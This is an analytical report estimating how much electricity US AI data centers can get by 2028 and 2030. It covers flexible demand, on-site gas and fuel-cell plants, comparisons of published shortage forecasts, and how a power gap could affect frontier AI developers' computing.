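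The 22 areas could take on 76 GW of new load if that load gave up 0.25% of its electricity, 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. The 76 GW equals 10% of current national peak demand, according to Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study*. Giving up 0.25% is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. The average cut would last about two hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data centers could unlock 76GW of US grid capacity through optional curtailment*, and many cuts would be partial.

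These cuts explain why Duke finds room for 76 GW while SemiAnalysis finds almost none. SemiAnalysis measures the power available to a customer who needs it in every hour, including when the grid is most strained.

Duke University's Nicholas Institute (2025), which published the study, calls it a "first-order estimate". It leaves out several factors that could make the real number much smaller.

It assumes that power can reach the new data centers, but the lines into a particular site may be full. A later study tested this at six possible sites for 500 MW data centers on one utility's actual network. Jesse Jenkins, a Princeton engineer who worked on it, described the results in *For data centers, a little flexibility goes a long way* (Roberts 2026). Two sites had essentially no constraint. The other four would need cuts for 7, 11, 13 and 35 hours a year. The longest cut lasted five hours at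 three of them, which suits a battery, but 16 hours at the other.

These results are encouraging, but they come from six sites on one network, and Camus, one of the study's partners, sells software for flexible connections. They also cover only the power lines. The region still needs enough generation, which a flexible data center can supply from its own batteries or generators. Camus's chief executive, Astrid Atkinson, says using batteries instead of gas at the more difficult sites would cost another $1–2 billion. At a tenth of SemiAnalysis's revenue estimate, a 500 MW site would earn about $5 billion a year, so the batteries could cover their extra cost if they let finished chips start five months sooner.

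Duke's method also treats high demand as the sign of grid strain. PJM's emergency in October 2026 came when demand was below its annual peak. A data center that had agreed to cut its use only near that peak would have kept running at full power. Real contracts would have to cover such days too, so data centers would lose somewhat more than 0.25%.

Other customers will use some of the same spare capacity. If they add the expected 70 GW to the national peak over five years, the grid will need new firm capacity just to keep the 76 GW of spare capacity that Duke estimated. Plant closures would also reduce that spare capacity. PJM's planners have already committed to serve more demand than its supply can cover while meeting its reserve target.

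### Who will agree to be flexible

The Nicholas Institute (2026) describes flexibility as a binding commitment that a utility can enforce, and says the next step is to demonstrate it in practice. The commitment matters because a utility can't rely on a data center to reduce demand if its operator might keep it running during an emergency.

Progress in 2026 was mixed. FERC rejected PJM's plan for flexible data centers. ERCOT can already curtail some large customers when balancing the Texas grid, and it was working on rules to take this into account when deciding whether to connect them, but Texas then stopped approving connections altogether. Constellation signed a 20-year, 270 MW contract under a new product that combines energy with added capacity, including by paying other customers to use less. The contract shows there is demand for flexibility, but it covers less than 1% of Duke's 76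 GW.

Developers also differ in how much of their computing they can interrupt. A company can save a training run's progress, pause the run and resume it two hours later. A company with millions of users can't shut down its service on a hot afternoon, though it might move some requests to another region. Most developers will probably prefer to switch to batteries or generators, which keeps all the computing running but costs more. Air pollution limits can also restrict the use of diesel generators.

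### RAND's 92 to 297 GW

In June 2026 RAND estimated the combined effect of reforms on all of these sources. It started with 66 barriers to more power, kept the 17 that federal officials could help remove by 2030, and sorted those into four groups.

| Group of reforms | Examples | Low estimate | High estimate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permits | Federal land for energy projects, shared environmental reviews | 16 GW | 54 GW | 38 GW |
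| Grid connections | New plants that use the connections of existing or retiring ones | 65 GW | 130 GW | 65 GW |
| Existing power lines | Sensors and software that let lines safely carry more | 0 GW | 7 GW | 7 GW |
| Backup and on-site power | Cleaner backup generators, payments for using less grid power | 11 GW | 106 GW | 95 GW |
| Total | | 92 GW | 297 GW | 205 GW |

Almost half of the difference between 92 and 297 GW comes from backup and on-site power. Many data centers already own generators, so the amount available depends mainly on how many owners take part and what regulators allow. A good tariff could change that amount quickly, but it might hardly change otherwise.

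RAND also adds up all the low estimates to get its low total and all the high ones to get its high total, so the high total requires every reform to go well by 2030. That could happen, because the reforms help each other. For example, a faster permit is worth more to a plant that can also get a grid connection. But failure in one group of reforms can therefore also hold back the others.

The connection reforms look the most practical. Constellation's transfer of rights to Crane shows how a plant can take over an existing connection without waiting for a new one. In a related approach, which RAND calls "surplus interconnection", a new plant shares a connection that an existing plant does not always use. For example, a battery could share the connection of a gas plant that runs only on days when demand is highest. The two can't both deliver full power through it at once, so together they may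 supply less in an emergency than the sum of their ratings.

RAND's estimates overlap with most of the other sources. New connection rules would help companies build batteries, and RAND's estimate for backup power covers much of what Duke counts as flexible demand. Adding RAND's 297 GW to Duke's 76 GW would therefore count some megawatts twice.

### What could be available by 2028 and 2030

Measuring these sources against RAND's forecast of 33 GW of net growth in grid capacity makes it easier to avoid double counting. The forecast includes almost no nuclear power, so restarts and uprates add to it. The 2028 figure for retirements assumes that closures are spread evenly over 2025–2030 and that half are delayed.

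The range for flexible demand is a judgment, since no region has tried it at this scale. The upper figure for 2028 is a tenth of Duke's 76 GW. The 2030 range runs from RAND's low estimate for backup and on-site power to half of Duke's figure. The table leaves out permit and connection reforms because they mostly help companies build plants that other rows or forecasts already count.

| Source | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | How to count it |
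| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **New supply** | | | |
| Reactor restarts | 1.6 GW | 2.2 GW | Add to RAND's forecast |
| Uprates | Up to 0.3 GW | 1.2–1.8 GW | Add to RAND's forecast |
| Batteries beyond those RAND expects | 8–16 GW | 13–26 GW | Add to RAND's forecast |
| **Avoided losses** | | | |
| Half of planned retirements delayed | Up to 15 GW | Up to 22 GW | Add to RAND's forecast, but not to today's supply |
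| **Better use of existing plants and lines** | | | |
| Flexible demand, including backup power | 0–8 GW | 11–38 GW | Subtract from the firm power that data centers need |
| Sensors and software for power lines | Close to 0 GW | 0–7 GW | Count only where full lines are the obstacle |

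## How much power data centers can generate on site

Developers who build their own power plants avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they still have to get equipment, fuel, permits and skilled workers.

### Off-grid, grid-connected and temporary plants

A fully off-grid data center has no working grid connection, so its own power plant has to cover every breakdown. Meta designed a campus in Ohio to run this way permanently, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

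Other data centers use both their own power plant and a grid connection. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of its own generators and permission to draw 250 MW from the grid. If all the generators failed, it would have to reduce its demand by 750 MW. New ERCOT rules allow similar arrangements in Texas, so a small connection can support a much larger site.

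Most developers plan to use their plants as "bridge power" until the utility connects them. The generators then become backup or move to another site. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, Vantage Data Centers has run a Virginia data center on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the utility couldn't connect it for many years. Bridge power can let a data center start running years earlier, but one that later switches to the grid will still need firm grid capacity.

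A data center can also take power from an existing plant next door, which adds nothing to the country's supply. In May 2026 Texas approved such a plan for a 760 MW data center next to an existing 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list about 2.9 GW of these projects in the state.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

The energy data company Enverus estimates that small turbines, piston engines and fuel cells can be running in 18–24 months (reported in Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). The sizes below come mostly from Holbrook and colleagues.

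| Equipment | Size of one unit | Time until it runs | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large turbines in a combined-cycle plant | About 400 MW | Up to 80 months | Developers compete with utilities for them |
| Smaller turbines, including converted jet engines | Tens of MW to 115 MW | 18–24 months | They burn more fuel per unit of electricity |
| Piston engines | 0.5–20 MW | 18–24 months | A large site needs hundreds |
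| Fuel cells | About 0.35 MW | 18–24 months | Nobody has run them at gigawatt scale |

With turbines scarce, developers more than tripled the engine capacity planned for data centers to 45 GW in the first half of 2026, according to *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026), an analysis for the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier, and now worry more about transformers and switchgear, which every type of plant needs.

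### Why accepting more downtime saves money

An off-grid plant needs spare generators, and the number depends on the size of each generator and how much downtime the customer accepts. Suppose a data center needs 1,000 MW, each generator works 95% of the time, and generators fail independently.

| Generators | Needed for full power 99% of the time | Needed for full power 99.99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
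| 10 MW engines | 111 (1,110 MW) | 116 (1,160 MW) |
| 200 MW turbines | 7 (1,400 MW) | 9 (1,800 MW) |

A 99% standard allows about 88 hours of reduced power a year, while 99.99% allows less than one hour. In the example, accepting the lower standard reduces the number of large turbines needed from nine to seven. The example also shows why engines need less spare capacity. Enverus estimates that engines and fuel cells can need as little as 10% extra capacity, compared with about 50% for large turbines. Spare generators don't protect against a pipeline failure, which could stop every generator at once.

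Developers used to ask for power that was available 99.999% of the time. Meta now aims for only 99% at many of its AI data centers, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the US grid at about 99.93%, so an off-grid plant can be less reliable than the grid and still satisfy some customers.

### Orders and deliveries

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter. But it expected only about 3 GW of US IT capacity to be powered on site by the end of the year. It projected over 40 GW by 2028, which would require thirteenfold growth in two years. Doubling every year would give 12 GW at the end of 2028, and tripling would give 27 GW.

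SemiAnalysis sells the data behind these figures. Thomas made a separate count from permits, company filings and satellite images in *Bypassing the Grid*, a report from the research firm Cleanview. He found 59 data centers with plans for about 90 GW of generators.

| Count, mid-2026 | All plans | Under construction | Operating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas | About 90 GW | About 1.1 GW | About 2 GW |
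| Martos | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | – |

Thomas's forecast of on-site generating capacity at the end of 2026 is only about 60% of what SemiAnalysis's implies. Thomas expects 2.8–3.2 GW of generators to be operating by then, while SemiAnalysis's figure is 3 GW of IT power. Facility power is about 30% higher than IT power, and Enverus's forecast implies 1.24 GW of generators for each gigawatt of demand. At those ratios, 3 GW of IT power needs about 4.8 GW of generators.

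The two independent counts differ even more on how much capacity is under construction. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted about 7.5 GW in March, mostly in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Martos includes plants that mainly serve data centers but aren't on their side of the meter, which probably explains part of the gap. Construction counts matter more than announcements, because a large plant that will be finished in 2028 should be under construction by early 2027.

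The figure of 75 GW of orders is plausible. More than half of the data center projects Martos tracks have no named equipment maker. If those projects also make up more than half of the tracked capacity, less than 95 GW has a named maker.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI has built on-site power faster than anyone else. At Colossus 1 in Memphis it ran as many as 35 turbines, then removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The site has since connected to the grid.

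For Colossus 2, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, in July 2025. The civil rights group NAACP says in a lawsuit that xAI installed turbines there between August 1 and December 18, and that at least 27 turbines with a total capacity of 495 MW were on site by April 2026. By mid-2026 xAI's two sites had 1.5 GW of turbines, three-quarters of the on-site generation Thomas found operating.

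This speed depended on Mississippi's permit exemption for temporary turbines. The state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant in March 2026, and in August xAI said that plant would replace the unpermitted turbines. The replacement could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

On October 30, a federal judge rejected xAI's claim that the turbines are "mobile sources" and let the NAACP's lawsuit continue (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). The NAACP has also asked for a preliminary injunction. If the court orders the turbines shut down before the permanent plant is ready, the world's largest AI data center could lose much of its power.

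### OpenAI in Shackelford County

OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 GW of IT power and more than 500 piston engines of 4.25 MW each. Holbrook and colleagues said in September 2026, based on SemiAnalysis's own tracking, that it would start operating "imminently". They probably meant the first part of the campus, since Epoch AI expected the whole site to be complete in late 2028.

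The engines can generate at least 2.1 GW in total, barely more than the 2.0 GW of facility power Epoch AI lists for the site. Unless OpenAI has ordered many more than 500 engines, it seems to be accepting very little spare capacity.

Texas makes on-site power projects easier. A company building a pipeline within the state needs approval from only one state agency, though it also needs land rights and federal permits for water crossings. Texas also has standard permits for some plants. One proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant got its permit in less than four weeks. Holbrook and colleagues note, however, that such a permit doesn't show that a project has a tenant, financing or gas.

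### Oracle's Project Jupiter

The buildings for Project Jupiter, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI in New Mexico, are nearly finished, but the site has no power. *How a law to allow microgrids made way* (Guzman, 2026) recounts how a 2025 state law allowed large private grids with little utility regulation. The project's power plant still needs an air permit and gas.

Jupiter's developers replaced their plan for gas turbines with a proposal for 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 92% less than the original design. The state supreme court lifted its pause on the permit process on September 17 (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026). But in October, state documents showed that updated modeling had doubled the expected pollutant concentrations, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour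 as wrangling over power continues* (2026). Oracle then offered to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 35%, according to KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026).

Regulators needed time to review the changes, so in November they and the developers asked to cancel a December 7 hearing. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that the decision will probably fall to the next administration. Governor-elect Deb Haaland plans to pause large data center projects on her first day in office.

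The gas pipeline is late too. Its builder missed an August 2026 deadline and now aims for February 2027. In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028, but the permit has been delayed since then. As of October, construction of the fuel cell plant had not started. If the permit arrives in mid-2027 and the plant takes 18–24 months to build, it will be finished in the first half of 2029, though Oracle could turn on some fuel cells sooner.

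### What delays on-site plants

Air permitting is a risk for both Jupiter and Southaven. Regulators calculate what a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. In most places, an engine or simple turbine plant that could emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides needs a full review, with pollution modeling, public comment and usually a year of monitoring data. The threshold is lower where the air already fails federal standards. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant emitting 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour would reach 250 tons at 259 MW. The other sizes in the table are based on the same emission rate.

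| Area | Yearly limit | Plant size that reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Areas that meet federal standards | 250 tons | 259 MW |
| Northern Virginia, Phoenix | 100 tons | 104 MW |
| Chicago, Salt Lake City, Las Vegas | 50 tons | 52 MW |
| Dallas, Houston | 25 tons | 26 MW |

A gigawatt of such equipment would exceed the limit everywhere. Developers can cap the equipment's operating hours or switch to fuel cells. At the emission rates planned for Jupiter, fuel cells produce about a sixtieth as much nitrogen oxide per kilowatt-hour as that equipment. Nebius, which is building a New Jersey data center for Microsoft, also switched to fuel cells after trouble getting a permit. Seven of the nine batches of computing it had promised Microsoft depended on the original gas plant opening in 2026.

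Pipelines take longer when they need federal approval. A 13-mile line in Louisiana, for utility plants that will serve Meta, is scheduled to take 19 months from application to operation. A data center near a pipeline may still not get enough gas. One planned campus has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines, but its pending air permit covers 5,230 MW.

Many projects stop for lack of financing before they reach these problems. Fermi America announced what it called the world's largest private grid, but it has no tenant, so it can't raise the money to build. Inexperience adds to the risk, since companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, according to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026).

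Labor becomes a larger problem as more sites start at once. SemiAnalysis forecasts a shortage of 288,000 data center construction workers in 2027. Engine plants don't require boilermakers, who are scarce, but they do require electricians, who are also needed to build the data center. Using factory-built sections can reduce on-site work by more than half.

Off-grid plants also have to stay stable without help from other generators. At Colossus 1, the chips' power use jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, which can wear out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries. Fuel cells deliver too little extra current in a short circuit for ordinary circuit breakers to detect the fault reliably, and they need supercapacitors to handle sudden jumps in demand. SemiAnalysis estimates that Jupiter will need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing example it cites is 58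 MW.

### The case that off-grid gas will stay small

Tim Hade, an executive at Voltus, said on a Latitude Media podcast that SemiAnalysis's 40 GW figure is impossible. He thinks an off-grid data center takes at least 36–48 months to build, partly because some electrical parts take 200 weeks to arrive. He expects 10 GW at best, mostly after 2028, and thinks flexible demand will contribute far more. Voltus sells flexible demand, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

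Hade's build time fits Jupiter, but xAI's turbines and the Virginia plant show that other projects can be built much faster. He also allowed only 18 months for SemiAnalysis's forecast to come true, although the end of 2028 was more than two years away. His claim that too few plants are under construction is stronger. Thomas's count supports it, and even Martos's higher count is less than half of 40 GW.

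Jigar Shah, a clean energy investor on the same podcast, argued that lenders won't finance off-grid data centers because they doubt the plants will work. Companies have still approved more spending on gas turbines for on-site plants at US data centers since the start of 2025 than has been approved in any foreign country, according to IEA data in Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power*.

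Shah expects developers to install the generators they have bought, but to connect the sites to the grid and run the generators for only 200 or 300 hours a year. The generators would then still help by making the sites' demand on the grid flexible, but the data centers would have to wait for their grid connections.

### A range for 2028 and 2030

The table converts generator capacity into the facility power it can support, using Enverus's ratio of 1.24 to 1, so that these estimates can be compared with demand. Historically, about 30% of proposed US gas projects have reached operation, according to Thomas, cited by Human Progress. That record comes mostly from ordinary power plants, so it is only a rough guide to on-site projects.

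| Assumption | Generators | Facility power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **End of 2028** | | |
| Thomas's low case for 2027 (5 GW) doubles in 2028 | 10 GW | 8 GW |
| Everything Martos found under construction opens, beside the 2 GW already running | 19 GW | 15 GW |
| Thomas's high case for 2027 (13 GW) doubles in 2028 | 26 GW | 21 GW |
| **End of 2030** | | |
| 30% of the plans Thomas found open | 27 GW | 22 GW |
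| Enverus's forecast for data centers | 28 GW | 22.5 GW |
| Half of SemiAnalysis's firm orders are running | 38 GW | 30 GW |
| 30% of the plans Martos found open | 57 GW | 46 GW |

On-site generation could plausibly supply 8–20 GW of facility power at the end of 2028 and 20–45 GW at the end of 2030. For 2028, the middle of the range looks most likely. Thomas's high case requires 10 GW to open in 2027, but he found only about 1 GW under construction in mid-2026. For 2030, the lower half is more likely. BloombergNEF calculates that meeting its forecast for US data centers would take 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 if the grid connects 10 GW of data centers a year, so reaching 45 GW of facility power by 2030 would be very fast.

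These plants are in addition to the solar panels and batteries on customers' property that RAND counts. But they partly overlap with flexible demand, because a generator that powers a data center all year can't also free up grid capacity by serving as its backup.

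## How large the gap could be in 2028 and 2030

Published estimates of the national power gap range from a small surplus to a 79 GW shortage. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the estimates include.

### Published estimates

Levitt and Giuffre of S&P Global expect the grid to have about 70 GW of surplus capacity in its tightest hours over the next few years. That figure accounts for new plants, closures and demand growth from customers other than data centers. Data centers have asked for about 85 GW by 2030, which leaves a shortage of 15 GW. Serving 85 GW reliably takes about 100 GW of capacity, which raises the shortage to 30 GW.

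The Niskanen Center estimates that the country will need 103–197 GW of extra capacity at peak hours by 2030, before subtracting any new supply. It adds 51 GW of growth from other customers to 33–109 GW from data centers, then raises the total by about 23% for reserves. Niskanen expects 118 GW of new supply, which would leave anything from a 15 GW surplus to a 79 GW shortage. It doesn't seem to subtract plants that will close from the 118 GW, so the shortage could be larger. But Niskanen also discounts new plants for poor performance at peak hours, so adding 23% for reserves may count some of the same risk twice.

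McKinsey's *Powering AI* projects a shortage of 30–55 GW by 2030. It adds 100 GW of planned plants to 40 GW of spare capacity, subtracts 50–75 GW of retirements and compares the result with 120 GW of demand growth. McKinsey also attributes 120 GW of growth to data centers alone, so the calculation appears to leave out growth in demand from factories, buildings and electric cars.

The most quoted estimate comes from an investment bank, Morgan Stanley, which has revised it several times.

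| Published | Period | Data center demand | Shortage before faster sources of power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | 2025–28 | 57 GW | 36 GW |
| November 2025 | Through 2028 | – | 44 GW |
| December 2025 | 2025–28 | – | 47 GW |
| February 2026 | By 2028 | 74 GW | 49 GW |
| August 2026 | 2026–28 | 68 GW | 38 GW |

The first version appears in an excerpt on ugebrev.dk, and the February version in Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026). In the August version, the bank starts with 68 GW of demand and subtracts 15 GW for data centers already under construction and 15 GW of available or contracted grid capacity (The Motley Fool, 2026). This assumes that data centers under construction have already arranged their power, but Project Jupiter's buildings in New Mexico are nearly finished and have none.

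The August figure is lower than December's partly because it covers one year fewer, so it isn't good evidence that the shortage is easing. Morgan Stanley also expects faster sources of power to fill much of the gap. *Capital alone no longer clears a site* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists gas turbines, fuel cells, sites beside nuclear plants and former Bitcoin mines that already have grid connections. In November 2025 the bank put the deficit at roughly 13 GW, apparently after counting such sources (*Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power*). The bank writes for investors, and its December note named companies likely to profit from the shortage (*Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap*, 2025).

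These figures can't be compared directly. Morgan Stanley estimates how much power data centers can access by 2028, while the other three compare generating capacity with demand in 2030. The four estimates also treat reserves, retirements and other customers differently, and none of the headline figures subtracts the power from plants that developers will build for themselves.

### A calculation with the same definitions throughout

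The calculation below is this report's own, not a published forecast. It starts at the end of 2025, adds growth in demand from AI and other customers, and subtracts each source of supply. All figures are in gigawatts, and "low" and "high" refer to the size of the gap.

| | 2028 low | 2028 middle | 2028 high | 2030 low | 2030 middle | 2030 high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added AI demand | 25 | 36 | 60 | 50 | 99 | 150 |
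| Growth from other customers | 31 | 36 | 42 | 51 | 60 | 70 |
| Spare capacity at the start | −40 | −10 | 0 | −40 | −10 | 0 |
| Net accredited grid additions | −49 | −38 | −26 | −88 | −66 | −44 |
| On-site plants | −8 | −14 | −20 | −20 | −30 | −45 |
| Flexible demand | 0 | −4 | −8 | −11 | −20 | −38 |
| **Gap at year-end** | **None (41 to spare)** | **6** | **48** | **None (58 to spare)** | **33** | **93** |

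AI demand is the facility power US AI data centers would use beyond the 15 GW they had at the end of 2025. The middle case assumes 50% annual growth. Growth from other customers ranges from Niskanen's 51 GW over five years to Bean's 70 GW.

Spare capacity is the least certain starting figure. The low case uses McKinsey's estimate of 40 GW. The high case uses zero, close to what Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found in June 2026 after subtracting required reserves. The middle case uses 10 GW, because demand probably used up some spare capacity in the first half of 2026.

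For grid additions, the low case uses the same SemiAnalysis team's forecast of 15 GW a year, rising to 20 GW. The high case uses RAND's forecast from 2026 onward and adds only the lower estimates for extra batteries, reactor restarts and uprates. The middle case is halfway between them.

On-site plants and flexible demand are largest in the high case because developers mostly buy generators or agree to power cuts when the grid can't serve them. If both were smaller than expected despite a severe shortage, the high-case gap would be 68 GW in 2028 and 145 GW in 2030.

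The calculation leaves out the solar panels and batteries that RAND expects other customers to install, because forecasts of those customers' peak demand may already account for them. If the forecasts ignore them completely, counting the panels and batteries would reduce the gap by roughly 12 GW in 2028 and 32 GW in 2030. That would eliminate the middle-case gap in 2028 and almost all of it in 2030. However, RAND's projections for these panels and batteries are weaker evidence than its figures for grid plants.

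Another simplification is that each gigawatt of facility power needs a gigawatt of accredited capacity, but data centers may never all draw full power at once. If their combined peak were 85% of their total facility power, the middle-case gap would fall to about 1 GW in 2028 and 18 GW in 2030.

The next table starts from the middle case and moves one input at a time across its full range. Negative numbers are surpluses.

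| Input that changes | Gap in 2028 | Gap in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI demand | −5 to 30 GW | −16 to 84 GW |
| Spare capacity at the start | −24 to 16 GW | 3 to 43 GW |
| Grid additions | −5 to 18 GW | 11 to 55 GW |
| Flexible demand | 2 to 10 GW | 15 to 42 GW |
| On-site plants | 0 to 12 GW | 18 to 43 GW |
| Growth from other customers | 1 to 12 GW | 24 to 43 GW |

Varying AI demand changes the estimated 2030 gap by 100 GW, more than twice as much as varying any other input. For 2028, the starting amount of spare capacity matters slightly more than AI demand.

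A middle-case gap of 6 GW in 2028 would be less than 1% of the record US peak demand of 760 GW, set in July 2025. Grid operators could cover it by accepting slightly smaller reserves, if regulators let them. The 33 GW gap in 2030 would be more than 4% of that peak and much harder to cover.

A forecast from the research firm Rystad Energy suggests that demand in 2028 could be well above the middle case. Rystad's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that the country will add 121 GW of data centers in 2027–2030, with 72 GW in 2027–28 and 49 GW in 2029–30. The 72 GW covers all data centers, but the middle case has AI adding only 28 GW in those two years. Rystad also accounts for each project's power supply, so its forecast implies that developers will find power for most of this capacity. For 2029–30, Rystad gives little weight to speculative projects,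 and its 49 GW is below the middle case's 63 GW.

### Were half of 2026's data centers late?

The middle case, applied to 2026, leaves about 5 GW to spare nationally. This is consistent with NERC's finding that every area had enough supply for normal summer conditions. If the estimate is right, the country as a whole had enough generation, and data centers that ran late for lack of power were waiting for connections, equipment or local supply.

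The research firm Sightline Climate (2026) expected 30–50% of the world's large data center capacity due in 2026 to miss its planned opening date. Developers planned to open at least 16 GW at about 140 sites that year, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Many news stories turned this forecast into a claim that half of the US data centers due in 2026 would be late or canceled.

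Sightline published a forecast, not a count of late projects. In *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) based it partly on 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped, and wrote that "it wouldn't be surprising" if 30–50% were late in 2026. TechSpot (2026) presented the worldwide 16 GW as a US figure and added cancellations to the claim, although Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations in total, according to Latitude Media (2026). In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported an estimate from a firm called Currence. Its numbers are identical to Sightline's, so it is not independent confirmation.

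According to Futurism (2026), which cites Bloomberg, Sightline's separate figure for the United States was 12 GW due to open in 2026, with only about a third under construction.

SemiAnalysis rejected the claim in June. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) cites satellite images showing that the two largest cloud companies alone are building more than 5 GW for themselves. It also argues that most of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic 2026 date. For example, one developer announced a 5 GW campus in Texas that would open its first 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images showed no construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for data centers that large cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for those they lease.

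The criticism of Sightline's construction count is convincing, but SemiAnalysis's stable forecast is weaker evidence. SemiAnalysis had already discounted developers' optimistic dates, so its forecast could hold even if many developers missed those dates. The percentages also seem to refer to total capacity at year-end. If capacity grew by half during the year, a 5% cut to that total would remove 15% of the year's additions.

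Both firms could be right, because many announced dates were too early but most projects with land, equipment and customers stayed close to a realistic schedule. Neither firm published a final count for 2026.

### How many delays came from power

Sightline attributes delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Even if 30–50% of the 12 GW it counts for the United States were delayed, and power caused every delay, the total would be only 4–6 GW.

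The cases Knuhtsen and colleagues describe show why the causes of delay are hard to separate. At Nebius's New Jersey site, late deliveries and slow installation of cooling equipment held up the first 50 MW. Later phases depended on a gas plant that had trouble getting a permit. Core Scientific, which was preparing a Texas site for the cloud company CoreWeave, reported delays from permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia servers. Project Jupiter is the clearest case of a delay caused by power, since it lacks both an air permit for its plant and a gas pipeline.

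Rystad Energy finds that slow construction will push nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 past its planned year, but it doesn't say how much of the delay comes from late transformers or other power equipment. McKinsey reports that community opposition postponed 4 GW of projects in the first quarter of 2026. Some of that opposition concerned electricity bills, but more power wouldn't necessarily have let those projects go ahead.

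### Local shortages

A national calculation subtracts one region's surplus power from another's shortage, even when no power line connects them. If one region has 20 GW to spare and another is 15 GW short, the national balance is a 5 GW surplus, but developers in the second region still lack 15 GW. PJM's 6.8 GW deficit for 2028/29 is larger than the middle-case national gap, although PJM may lower that figure when it recalculates demand.

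Data centers are concentrated in a few states. Those in Virginia will need 16.6 GW from utilities in 2026 and those in Texas 13.5 GW, according to S&P Global (2026). EPRI expects data centers to use 41–59% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, up from 25%, and more than 20% in seven other states (E&E News, *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). The IEA found that planned data centers in Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the local grids can support at peak, though it doesn't expect developers to build them all (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

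Developers can avoid some local shortages by building elsewhere. But Levitt and Giuffre note that even in a region with enough generation, a gigawatt campus can overload nearby lines and have to wait for new transformers and breakers.

Local decisions can delay more capacity than the middle-case gap for 2028. Rystad Energy estimates that a new pause on Texas permits from January until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW, or about 7 GW if agencies then took six to eight months to issue approvals. Extending the pauses by another year would delay more than 10 GW, though Rystad expects most of that capacity to be running by the end of 2030. About half of the planned capacity in Texas is in projects that would generate their own power, but the September pause on environmental permits covered those projects too.

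## From a national shortage to a delay in frontier computing

In the middle case for 2028, US AI data centers would demand about 51 GW of power and get 45 GW. Frontier developers would not necessarily face the same percentage shortfall, because they use only part of the country's AI computing and can pay more for it than most other users.

### Who would go without

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The five are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta. OpenAI used 10–15% of the total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because they depend on a guess that each lab gets about half of its parent company's chips. The remaining AI chips probably run smaller developers' models, image and video generators,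 and the systems that choose posts and ads for social networks.

OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing has been growing. Its power capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Its computing grew faster than its power, about fourfold each year, from around 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, because newer chips do more work per watt. The world's total AI computing only tripled in 2025.

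A developer that can't get power for a new site can rent chips that are already running. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's deals with xAI's parent company will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, twice what Anthropic spent on all its computing in an average month of early 2026. That is strong evidence that a leading developer will pay heavily to avoid waiting. But xAI is also a frontier developer, so the deals moved computing from one frontier developer to another without increasing their combined total.

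Long contracts also limit how much computing a developer can take from others, since much of the world's supply is already committed for years. Anthropic has warned that its suppliers, which also build AI products, could put their own needs first, Forlini reports. Either side can cancel the deals with xAI's parent on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027.

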